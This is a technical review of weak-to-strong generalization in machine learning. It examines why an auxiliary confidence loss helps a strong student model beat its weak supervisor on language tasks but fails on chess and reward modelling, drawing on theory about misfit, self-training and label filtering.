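Given how the loss works, most errors should survive in the set whose labels are wrong where the ceiling is least confident, because the student probably has little knowledge to correct them with. In the set whose labels are wrong on the clearest examples, a student that has already learned the right rule from the other labels should be able to correct the errors. But if the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, this set flips 40% of the labels, all on examples that are easy for the ceiling. The student could learn the reversed rule during the warm-up, and the loss would then reinforce it.

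Making the supervisor less predictable doesn't seem to be enough to make students more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to ordinary weak labels, the students became worse at imitating their supervisor, especially early in training, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

### When the supervisor's answer is in the prompt

In the hardest test for the loss, Burns and colleagues gave every prompt an extra sentence with the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", so the student could match its supervisor by repeating one word.

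| Training | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The naive students copied their supervisors almost perfectly. Students trained with the loss did better on several tasks, but on average they recovered less than a twentieth of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The paper doesn't say whether the ± figures show the spread between tasks or the uncertainty in the average. If 0.108 is the uncertainty, the true average could easily be zero.

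The loss fails here because the student learns to copy its supervisor during the warm-up, when the targets come mostly from the weak labels and copying is the easiest way to match them. By the time α is large, the student's hardened prediction is usually the supervisor's answer. Suppose the true class is 0, the weak label is 0.7 and the student has learned to copy it. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.925, which trains the student to be more confident in the supervisor's mistake.

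A shorter warm-up probably wouldn't solve this, because the verdict is so easy to copy that the student would learn to use it almost immediately.

The experiment matters because human supervisors may be much easier for future models to predict than small models were for these students. A model could learn that raters prefer confident answers, even wrong ones, and then roughly predict a rater's answer without seeing it in the prompt. The trend with size could also reverse, since larger language models are generally better at predicting human text.

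Real raters are unlikely to be as predictable as a verdict printed in the prompt, so a PGR near zero is a pessimistic estimate for human supervision. A PGR of nearly 0.8 may be an optimistic one. Nobody knows where human supervision of a much stronger model would fall between the two. A useful next experiment would be to give the student hints that match the supervisor's answer 60%, 80% or 95% of the time and measure how quickly the benefit of the loss disappears as the match rate rises.

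### Removing the wrong labels instead

A developer can also try to remove wrong labels before training, but the questions that remain may be easier. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found this with mathematics problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* They used small chat models to supervise much larger models from the same families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. The supervisor answered each question ten times, with written reasoning, and the team kept the question only if one answer came up often enough.

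Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but the student improved at first and then got worse. The supervisor is least consistent on hard questions, so the filter removed many of them. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. The trained student answered the discarded questions, and the team kept its answers only where they were consistent. They then trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets of answers. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the best results were:

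| Model or training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.8% |
| Student trained on all weak labels | 75.2% |
| Student after filtering | 80.3% |
| Student after filtering and relabelling | 81.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 80.4% |

Adding the student's own answers raised accuracy only when they were filtered for consistency. The gain was 0.7 to 1.9 points across four different thresholds for the first stage. Adding all the answers usually lowered accuracy.

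Shi and colleagues didn't test the confidence loss, but their results show an advantage and a weakness of it. The loss keeps every question in the training set, so the student still trains on the hard ones. But it also uses the student's answer to every question, including the kind of unreliable answers that Shi and colleagues had to leave out.

EleutherAI had less success with filtering. It trained simple classifiers on the large model's internal activations to predict the weak labels, then typically removed the 10% of examples where the classifier and the label disagreed most. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than students from ordinary weak-to-strong training. Disagreement with a classifier does not reliably indicate a wrong label, especially when the classifier has learned from the same labels.

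### Correction or sharper confidence?

The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor, but it also strengthens weak labels that favor the same class as the student's prediction. If the weak label is 0.6 and the hardened prediction is 1, the target at α = 0.75 is 0.9. This gives a much stronger training signal when the weak label is correct but uncertain, which could improve accuracy even if the student never overruled a wrong label.

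Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the confidence of the training labels can affect accuracy even when the class each label favours stays the same. As they moved the labels steadily closer to 0.5, accuracy dropped rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with *reverse cross-entropy*, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. Both losses used labels with the same errors, so the difference came from how they handled uncertainty.

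A second result weakly supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that the confidence loss with α = 0.2 slightly improved GPT-2 students on a dataset about harmless replies. At that value, the student can directly outweigh the supervisor's labels only when they are fairly close to 0.5, so the improvement is unlikely to come from overruling the supervisor's confident errors.

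The agreement measurements rule out the simplest form of this explanation. Moving a prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 makes it more confident but doesn't change its class, so it can't affect agreement or accuracy. The 2023 students did change their answers, mostly where the supervisor was wrong. The measurements can't show whether this happened because the loss counteracted wrong labels or because it strengthened correct ones, which then taught the student a better rule.

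Two extra training runs could separate these effects. One would round the weak labels to 0 or 1 and use plain cross-entropy, which gives a stronger signal but never lets the student overrule a label. The other would use the student's hardened prediction only where it agrees with the weak label. If either run matched the full confidence loss, the student wouldn't need to overrule the supervisor. None of these studies reports such a comparison. Xu and colleagues found the confidence loss more accurate than plain cross-entropy in 7 of 12 cases, mostly by small margins, but that result doesn't show which effect was responsible.

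Measuring the student's calibration would also help. If the loss only sharpened predictions, the student would become more confident without becoming more accurate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that researchers had not studied calibration enough in this setting. A calibration test would have to account for overconfidence, which the loss encourages at α = 0.75 even in a student that corrects many errors.

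## Why can a student's own guesses improve on its labels?

Some of the theories below explain why a student can beat its supervisor, and others explain why a model can improve by retraining on its own answers. None analyses the auxiliary confidence loss directly. Most imply that the student's guesses help when they are more accurate than the labels and don't repeat the labels' errors, but the theories differ on whether confidence itself helps.

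### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the student's gain to its *misfit*, which is how far its predictions still are from the weak labels after training. Their theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, and it measures every quantity as an average squared difference:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

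Both errors are relative to the truth, so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The student must be able to represent the true answers exactly. The set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer. Finally, training must find the function in the set closest to the weak labels.

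The proof treats the student, the truth and the weak labels as three points and uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student is the point in its set closest to the labels. The truth is also in the set, and because the set is convex, so is the whole line between the student and the truth. Moving from the student along that line can't bring it closer to the labels, so the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

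For example, suppose two inputs both have a true value of 3, and the student must give both the same value. The supervisor labels them 2 and 6, so its average squared error is 5.

| Student's prediction | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

A student trained on the labels predicts 4, their average. Its error is then 1, which is 4 lower than the supervisor's, and this gain equals its misfit. If the supervisor had labelled both inputs 4, the student could have copied it perfectly, and both misfit and gain would be zero. This is roughly what happened when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt.

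### Does more disagreement mean more accuracy?

The theorem applies to naive fine-tuning, where the student has come as close to its labels as it can. It doesn't imply that a loss which raises disagreement with the labels must raise accuracy. In the table, increasing the misfit from 4 to 5 either removes the student's error or quadruples it, depending on which direction the student moves.

Charikar and colleagues see the confidence loss as in the spirit of their result, because it reduced the student's agreement with its teacher and improved the student. They suggest that classification may need such extra loss terms. But they also note that under their assumptions any misfit is "in the correct direction", while in classification the kind of disagreement may matter.

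Misfit matches a gain in accuracy only if the student is the better model to begin with. When they swapped the two models in their experiments, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. The same reversal happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation.

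The theorem's assumptions also hold only loosely on real data. In three tests on predicting molecular properties, the team chose the supervisor with the lowest error minus misfit, which is the theorem's upper limit on the student's error. This choice produced the best student in two of the tests. But for two of the datasets the limit was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

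Language tasks usually use cross-entropy, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to it. Their measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the weak label w to the student's prediction p:

KL(p‖w) = p log(p/w) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − w))

The student's cross-entropy on the true labels is then at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus the average misfit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes a similar extension and keeps the convexity assumption.

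The extension requires the student to minimise KL(p‖w), but ordinary training minimises cross-entropy to the weak labels, which amounts to minimising KL(w‖p). The extension also requires convexity, and the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k output layers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. In their experiments, k is usually 100.

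They tested this method with the smallest GPT-2 model as the supervisor and three larger ones as students, on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. Under the theorem, the misfit should be at most the gain plus an error term, but it was consistently larger than the gain. One reason is that the students couldn't represent the truth exactly. Even when trained on true labels, they had a noticeable test loss.

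KL misfit also measures something different from the agreement rates that Burns and colleagues reported. If the weak label gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.9, they agree on the class, but the KL misfit is 0.23 whichever class is correct. If class 1 is correct, the student's loss is 0.11 and the supervisor's is 0.51. If class 0 is correct, the student's loss is 2.30 and the supervisor's is 0.92. A confidence term can therefore raise the misfit just by making the student's predictions more confident, and whether this helps depends on whether those predictions were right.

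### Why confident predictions might help

Xu and colleagues drop the assumptions that the student's set of functions is convex and contains the truth. They average over everything random in the training of both models and get the same inequality with an extra term, which they call the residual:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

The inequality guarantees a gain only when the misfit is larger than the residual. The residual is the size of the student's error multiplied by the student's distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. If the student matches that average, the residual is zero and the student's gain equals the misfit.

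One example has a linear supervisor and a very wide student, trained with squared error. The supervisors' weights vary across training runs with variance B, and the student is trained on n labels for d-dimensional inputs, where n is less than d. As the student gets wider, its misfit approaches B(1 − n/d) and the residual approaches zero. With half as many labels as dimensions, the student gains at least B/2.

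In this ideal case, the student improves by averaging out errors specific to individual supervisors, but errors that all the supervisors share would remain. Consistent with this, the team found that students trained on the combined predictions of several supervisors had a lower test loss than students trained on a single supervisor's, mostly because of lower variance, but a much larger bias remained.

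The link to the confidence loss comes from splitting the KL misfit into two parts:

KL(p‖w) = R(p, w) − H(p)

Here R(p, w) = −p log w − (1 − p) log(1 − w) is the reverse cross-entropy, and H(p) is the entropy of the student's prediction. Substituting this into the inequality gives

student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − R(p, w) + H(p) + residual

Lower entropy makes the right-hand side smaller, so Xu and colleagues conclude that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors. They cite the confidence loss as an example.

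This is weaker support than it sounds, because lowering the entropy also changes the other terms. Suppose the true class is 1, the weak label is 0.6 and the student confidently predicts 0.1. Its entropy is low, and without the residual the limit on its loss would be −0.04. Its actual loss is 2.30, so the residual must be at least 2.34. A student that confidently gives the right answer, 0.9, has the same entropy, so the result still depends on whether the student is right.

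The experiments with reverse cross-entropy are more informative about the role of confidence. For a fixed weak label, R(p, w) is a straight-line function of p, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, on whichever side the supervisor favours. Training on it makes the student fully confident but never lets it overrule a label on that example. Xu and colleagues compared five losses on two sets of preference data, with six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models on each. One of the new losses, *confidence-adaptive cross-entropy*, uses reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Another, *symmetric cross-entropy*, comes from earlier work and adds the two together on every example. The averages over the six pairs are:

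| Loss | CAI-Harmless accuracy | HH-RLHF accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
| Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy | 95.54% | 68.38% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.31% | 68.65% |

The confidence loss and reverse cross-entropy both beat ordinary cross-entropy on HH-RLHF by 0.6 to 0.7 points and do slightly worse than it on CAI-Harmless. Reverse cross-entropy has no term that favours the student's own answer, so sharper training targets could explain most of the confidence loss's small gain here. The two mixed losses do better still on average. But these gains are far smaller than those on language tasks in 2023, where students changed many of their answers, so sharpening may matter less on those tasks.

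### Learning the right labels before the wrong ones

The misfit results compare finished models and provide little information about how training produces them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows the training of a small nonlinear network on the labels of a linear one. Each artificial input has three patches, much like pieces of an image. Two contain signals that indicate the class, and the third is noise.

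Some signals are easy and some are hard. A hard signal can appear as a pattern or as its exact negative, and both indicate the same class. A linear network can't use it, because any weight that helps with the pattern hurts equally with its negative. The student has a hidden layer, so it can use one unit for each version.

Suppose 60% of inputs contain only easy signals, 30% contain one easy and one hard signal, and 10% contain only hard signals. The supervisor can label the first two groups correctly, but it is right only half the time on the third, so about 5% of its labels are wrong. The student can do better because of the mixed inputs. The supervisor labels them correctly using the easy signal, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard signal means. It can then classify the hard-only inputs correctly, even though half of their labels are wrong. The proof requires mixed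 inputs to be much more common than hard-only ones.

With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with some of its training labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its test error rose again to about the supervisor's level. With less data, the student can fit all the labels and still do well, as long as the dataset isn't too small.

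This may explain both the warm-up and the self-term. Early in training, the student's guesses on hard-only inputs are no better than chance. Later, they are correct where the labels are wrong, and a large α could keep further training from undoing them.

Neither the theorem nor the experiment includes a confidence term, so this remains a conjecture. The student also starts from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model may already represent the hard signal. The harm in this setup comes from training until the student fits every label, but the students in the 2023 experiments often got worse during their first pass through the data.

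Limiting the number of labels can also filter out a supervisor's errors, even without early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor. The student trains without regularisation until it fits its labels exactly, yet it can still beat the supervisor if the number of labels is in the right range. With too few labels, the student doesn't learn enough about the task, and with too many, it also reproduces the supervisor's noise. They cite a large study of language models that found a similar upper limit, beyond which more labels from the supervisor removed the student's advantage.

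If having few labels already keeps a naive student from learning its supervisor's errors, the confidence loss should help little on small datasets and more on large ones. A simple experiment could test this by training students with and without the loss on datasets of different sizes.

### Retraining on the model's own answers

Research on *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions, is closer to the confidence loss. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that one round of self-training can improve accuracy when the given labels contain random errors. In their setup, a gap separates two classes of points, and each label has some probability of being flipped, called the noise rate. They train a simple linear classifier on these labels, use it to relabel all the training points, and train again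 on the new labels.

Relabelling makes better use of the existing data without adding any. The first classifier combines evidence from many points, so it can correct a randomly flipped label on a point far from the boundary. Its own mistakes are mostly near the boundary. If the new labels are more accurate than the old ones, the second classifier has a cleaner training set.

The advantage is greatest when the labels are very noisy. With a noise rate r, the proven upper bounds on the error shrink exponentially, at a rate that depends on (1 − 2r)² for the first classifier and on about 1 − 2r for the second. At 45% noise, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. The proof requires enough examples for the first classifier to beat the given labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes d/(1 − 2r)² examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions and 45% noise, that is 10,000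 examples.

Whether retraining helps also depends on the gap between the classes. In a simulation with a wide gap, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%, but it made no difference with a narrow gap and the same noise.

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, allow the classes to overlap and let the model retrain many times. They calculate the error under the best possible settings, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The improvement comes mainly from hard labels, which remove noise. Soft labels also carry information about the model's uncertainty, but this information reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points in the simplest test, where the labels were correct. This fits the stronger results for hard bootstrapping in the image experiments.

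Retraining too many times can destroy the benefit. In a version with balanced classes and very strong regularisation, endless retraining reduces the model's accuracy to chance if the number of examples per dimension is below the square of the noise variance in the inputs. With a variance of 1.2, that limit is 1.44 examples per dimension. The model learns the useful direction in the first few rounds, then its uncertainty keeps growing.

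Unbalanced classes can also make the model's decision boundary shift during retraining until it assigns most inputs to one class. Takanami and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier's offset early and then retraining only its direction. The adaptive threshold in the confidence loss has a similar purpose.

The confidence loss updates its hardened predictions at every step, far more often than either of these methods does. But it keeps the supervisor's labels in every target, while repeated retraining discards them after the first round. Keeping these labels should slow any drift.

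### How good the first guesses must be

Self-training can also make a bad classifier worse. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) studies a classifier that relies partly on a misleading feature, one that indicated the class in the original training data but doesn't in the new data. Entropy minimisation on the new data removes this reliance if the classifier is accurate enough at the start and the classes are well separated. Otherwise, it can increase the reliance, because the model reinforces its existing bias.

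*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for deep networks. It assumes *expansion*, roughly that any small group of examples in a class has many neighbours in the same class. Neighbours are inputs that differ only slightly, such as an image and a slightly altered copy of it. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) explains that the classes must also be far enough apart that neighbours rarely belong to different classes.

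Suppose the model's guesses are wrong on 10% of a class, and the neighbourhood of those examples covers 30% of the class. The model then labels at least two-thirds of the neighbourhood correctly. If training also requires neighbours to get the same answer, the correct labels can replace the wrong ones. But if the guesses are wrong on 60% of the class, the wrong answers are in the majority and can spread instead.

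These results require the model's own guesses to be well above chance already, and the classes to be separate enough for correct guesses to spread without crossing the boundary between them. Pretraining may help meet the second condition. If a large language model already represents true and false answers very differently, its correct guesses should generalise well. However, the confidence loss doesn't require similar inputs to get the same answer, so it relies on the network's shared weights for that consistency.

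The theory for random flips transfers badly to a weak supervisor, whose errors follow rules. Das and colleagues also tested *consensus-based retraining*, which keeps only the examples where the model's prediction matches the given label. On CIFAR-10 images with very noisy labels, the results were:

| Labels | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Given labels | 32.6% |
| Model's predictions | 59.3% |
| Predictions that match the given label | 76.2% |

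Plain training on these labels gave a test accuracy of 57.8%, retraining on all the model's predictions gave 60.1%, and retraining on only the predictions that matched the labels gave 63.8%. Agreement is good evidence that a label is correct here because the label errors are random, so a model's mistake is unlikely to match one.

A student that copies its supervisor weakens that evidence. If a supervisor were right on 60% of two-choice questions, a student were right on 67.5%, and their errors were independent, the answers they agree on would be right 76% of the time. In the earlier example, where a naive student copied 280 of its supervisor's 400 errors, the shared answers would be right only 66% of the time. Dropping the questions they disagree on would also remove the corrections that the confidence loss is meant to protect.

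### When self-labelling makes a student worse

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) found in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* that a student's own labels can be worse for training than its supervisor's, even when more of them are correct. They trained student language models of up to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and logical reasoning. The students got more answers right than their supervisors. The team then used each student to relabel the training data and trained a second version of it on the new labels.

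The second version did worse than the first. Combining the student's labels with the supervisor's worked better than using the student's alone, but not as well as using the supervisor's alone. Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety in the student's answers. As evidence of overconfidence, they cite questions the student got wrong even though its supervisor had labelled them correctly. These errors show that the student sometimes contradicts correct labels, but a student can do that without being very confident.

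The explanations above differ in how well they fit this failure:

- **Misfit** predicts that there will be no improvement. The second version can represent the first one's answers exactly, so in the ideal case its misfit is zero and it gains nothing. This doesn't explain why it got worse.
- **Low entropy** points in the wrong direction if the diagnosis of overconfidence is right, because it treats a more confident student as more likely to succeed.
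- **Early label correction** predicts a failure if the student has already fitted some of its supervisor's errors before it relabels the data. The new labels would then preserve those errors.
- **Self-training theory** predicts success if one looks only at accuracy, since the student's labels were better than the supervisor's. But the proofs also assume separated classes, and some assume random errors. If the student's errors are systematic, retraining can reinforce them, as the work on misleading features found.

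The last two explanations fit best. They also agree with the replications in which EleutherAI found no consistent gain from relabelling, and Shi and colleagues found a gain only after removing the student's less reliable answers.

The confidence loss is less extreme than this kind of relabelling. It uses the student's guesses while the student is still learning and keeps the supervisor's label in the target for every example. But at α = 0.75, that label can't outweigh the student's guess, so the loss could fail in the same way on examples the student consistently gets wrong.

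## Why did it not solve chess and reward modelling?

OpenAI tried the confidence loss on reward modelling, and it didn't work. No result for chess has been published. The 2023 version of the loss doesn't fit the chess task, in which the student writes out a move, and Burns and colleagues give figures for it only on language tasks.

### What OpenAI reported

Burns and colleagues found that a different method worked best for each family of tasks. On language tasks it was the confidence loss, on chess it was bootstrapping through intermediate models, and on reward modelling it was *generative fine-tuning*, an extra round of training on unrated conversations. They write that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings.

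Burns and colleagues are more specific in their announcement of 14 December 2023, where they write that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", the data used to train the reward models. They give no number, so the loss may have made the students worse or had no effect. They don't mention trying it on chess.

### A chess move has no threshold

The threshold rule requires the student's probability for class 1 on each example. In chess, the student model writes out a move instead of choosing between two classes, so there is no class that should contain half of the answers.

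Burns and colleagues found that naive fine-tuning on chess gave a PGR close to zero with the smallest supervisors. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Longer training may be one reason. The chess students made five passes over 50,000 puzzles with no early stopping, while the language students made two passes and could stop early, so the chess students had more time to copy their supervisors' bad moves.

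Some of the large students solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. The models could already play chess because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 Elo or higher. PGR doesn't show this damage, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and the strong ceiling. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that a method has succeeded only if the student also beats a strong model that had no weak supervision, a test that some of the chess students failed.

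This makes chess seem like a good task for the confidence loss. If the student's own moves are better before training than after it, a loss that helps preserve those moves should help.

Another experiment also suggests that large models need little teaching to solve chess puzzles. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. Even when every training puzzle was rated 800 or less, the models did well on the full test set, though on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without fine-tuning. A weak supervisor probably gets many easy puzzles right, so it may be its wrong moves on harder puzzles that harm the strong model's performance. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels was not a general solution for either chess or language tasks.

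### A chain of models

Weak-to-strong training worked on chess only when the gap between supervisor and student was small, so Burns and colleagues bootstrapped through two intermediate models, replacing one large step with three small ones. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

This raised PGR, especially for the larger students. With the chain, accuracy kept rising as the gap between the models grew, whereas it had levelled off with naive fine-tuning.

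Suppose, as an invented example, that the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the next three models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on true labels. If the supervisor trains the last model directly, with a PGR of 0.05, the student solves 23%. If each model instead supervises the next, with a PGR of 0.4 at each step, the three students solve 28%, 41% and 56%, and the last one recovers about 0.6 of the full gap.

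A chain of intermediate students should help even if PGR doesn't depend on the size of the step. At a PGR of 0.1 per step, three equal steps would recover 0.19 of the full gap, compared with 0.1 for a single step. But in preliminary runs on reward models, where PGR was roughly constant, the chain did not help, and on language tasks it helped only slightly. An intermediate student probably passes on mistakes that it copied from its own supervisor, so its labels are less useful than their accuracy suggests.

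### Could the loss work on written moves?

The 2014 form of hard bootstrapping needs no threshold, because it uses the most likely class however many classes there are. If every possible move counts as a class, the loss for one puzzle becomes:

L = −(1 − α) log P(supervisor's move) − α log P(student's move)

P is the probability that the student gives to a move, and "student's move" means the move to which it currently gives the highest probability. Generating that move for every puzzle during training would take extra computing time. The student seems less likely to collapse into giving one answer than on yes-or-no questions, since no single move is legal in every position. Burns and colleagues report no such experiment.

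Applying the loss to each token separately would take less compute, but it would protect the student much less from the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor's move is "Qxc1+" and the student prefers "Rxe8+". At the first character, the self-term can favour "R" over "Q". But in ordinary training, the model then receives the supervisor's "Q" as the text so far and predicts what follows. Its most likely continuation is now the best queen move, so from the second character on, the self-term no longer supports the rook move.

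The product loss, which Burns and colleagues thought might suit text generation, needs no threshold either. With three candidate moves, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives these targets:

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Student's probability | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

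The target still favours the student's choice, B, but this works only if the supervisor provides probabilities. The chess labels in the 2023 experiments give a single move, which amounts to a probability of 1 for A and 0 for every other move. The products for B and C are then zero and the target is 1 for A, so training with the product loss is the same as naive fine-tuning.

Even with full probabilities, the loss only delays the supervisor's victory. In the table, the target for A is higher than the student's current probability and the target for B is lower, so training moves the student towards A. If wₖ and pₖ are the two models' probabilities for move k, and the target stays constant during each update, the gradient on the student's scores is p − T, with

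Tₖ = wₖpₖ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

This is the gradient of −log Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ. The sum is the chance that a move drawn from the supervisor matches one drawn from the student. That chance is highest when the student puts all its probability on the supervisor's favourite, so with enough training on this one puzzle, the student would always play A. The hardened loss can let a student keep its own answer, and this difference may be why the product loss did so much worse in OpenAI's preliminary runs.

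### Reward modelling fits the formula

The confidence loss applies to reward models without any changes, since each comparison has two possible answers and a soft weak label.

Collapse isn't a danger in reward modelling either. The student scores each reply without knowing which one comes first, and its prediction p depends only on the difference between the two scores. Raising every score by the same amount leaves every p unchanged, and swapping the two replies turns p into 1 − p. The student therefore can't collapse to always preferring the second reply, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would be enough.

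The median rule should also work better in reward modelling than on language tasks if the order of the replies is random, because the reward models trained in batches of 220 comparisons instead of 32. In a batch of 220, a student that ranked every pair perfectly would have about 3% of its hardened predictions wrong on average, compared with 7% in a batch of 32.

So the failure must have another cause. The results for the other methods on the same data give some clues:

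| Training | PGR on reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Naive | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
| Naive, stopped at the best step | About 0.05 higher |
| Generative fine-tuning first | About 0.1 to 0.2 higher |
| Generative fine-tuning and the best step | About 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Confidence loss | Did not work, no figure published |

The gaps in reward modelling are also small in absolute terms. The paper's chart of reward-model accuracy runs from 60% to 72%, including models trained on true labels, while its chart for language tasks runs from 50% to 100%.

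### Was there little overfitting to undo?

On language tasks, naive students often improved and then declined during training, and part of the confidence loss's benefit came from preventing that decline. The reward models declined less, so they had less to gain from this. Stopping at the best step added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 on language tasks. The reward models also trained for one pass through the data instead of two, which may explain some of the difference.

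Burns and colleagues measured the two declines, but nobody has tested whether the smaller one explains why the confidence loss failed. It can't be the whole explanation, because on language tasks the confidence loss improved performance much more than stopping training at the best point would have.

Even at its best training step, a typical naive reward model had recovered only about 0.15 of the performance gap. These students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they did copy errors. But the confidence loss relies on an earlier phase in which the student is much better than its labels, and these students had no such phase.

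If the supervisor is right on 62% of comparisons and the ceiling is 70%, a student with a PGR of 0.1 is right on 62.8%. Once α passes one half, the student's hardened predictions outweigh the supervisor's labels, even though they are right less than one percentage point more often. In the earlier language example, a PGR of 0.25 put the student at 67.5%, compared with 60% for its supervisor, so there was much more to gain from relying on the student's predictions.

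### Did the student lack a clear idea of a good reply?

A student may learn little from weak labels because the concept they point to isn't *salient*, meaning the pretrained model doesn't readily represent it. Truth or sentiment may be a fairly prominent property of a text, whereas a rater's choice between replies depends on a mixture of accuracy, tone, length and whatever else the rater cared about. In the 2024 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest low salience as a possible reason for the poor reward-model results.

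The output layer's starting weights may add to the problem. On language tasks, the student's new output layer copies the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which could already be related to right and wrong answers. But the reward model's output layer copies the weights for an arbitrary token, so its first scores have no particular connection to quality.

Generative fine-tuning is meant to make the concept more salient. Before any training on preferences, the team trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies, without using the ratings. The idea comes from earlier work in which a model trained to predict the text of online reviews came to represent their sentiment clearly, without labels marking them as positive or negative.

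The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. It also improved the strong ceiling, and the team used this new ceiling to calculate PGR, so the gain isn't just a result of comparing a better student with an old reference. PGR also rose when the supervisors received the same extra training. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student may have learned from better examples than its supervisor could have produced.

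This makes low salience the best-supported explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The team didn't measure whether the reward models represented preferences more clearly after the training. It might have helped simply by making the students familiar with the conversation format.

Burns and colleagues did measure salience on some of the language tasks, using linear probes on the frozen model. The more accurate a probe is, the more directly the model represents the concept. With true labels throughout, the average results were:

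| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tune on weak labels, then train a probe on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tune the whole model on true labels | 82% |

The middle row mixes the two kinds of labels. Surprisingly, training on a supervisor's partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naive student's own answers, so a student can represent the truth better than its answers suggest. The early part of training with the confidence loss may help by bringing that knowledge out. If weak labels are worse at bringing out knowledge about preferences, the student's own predictions will still be poor when α reaches its maximum.

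The most useful missing experiment is to apply the confidence loss after generative fine-tuning. If low salience was the obstacle, the loss should start to help. If the loss still didn't help, the cause would more likely be something about the preferences themselves.

### Are preferences too noisy for confidence?

People often disagree about which of two replies is better. Entropy minimisation works best when the classes overlap little, but a pair of nearly equal replies doesn't clearly belong to either class. The confidence loss would still push the student towards predicting that one reply is better.

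Disagreement among raters limits a reward model's accuracy. Suppose each rater picks the more popular reply 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on about 75% of pairs, and a model that always predicted the more popular reply would match a single rater only 85% of the time.

But this kind of noise can't explain a low PGR by itself. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

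e + (1 − 2e)a

The noise multiplies both the gap between supervisor and ceiling and the student's gain over the supervisor by 1 − 2e. This factor cancels in the PGR, so the average PGR stays the same and only becomes harder to measure. Noise could change the result only if it affected training or fell mainly on pairs where one model does better than another.

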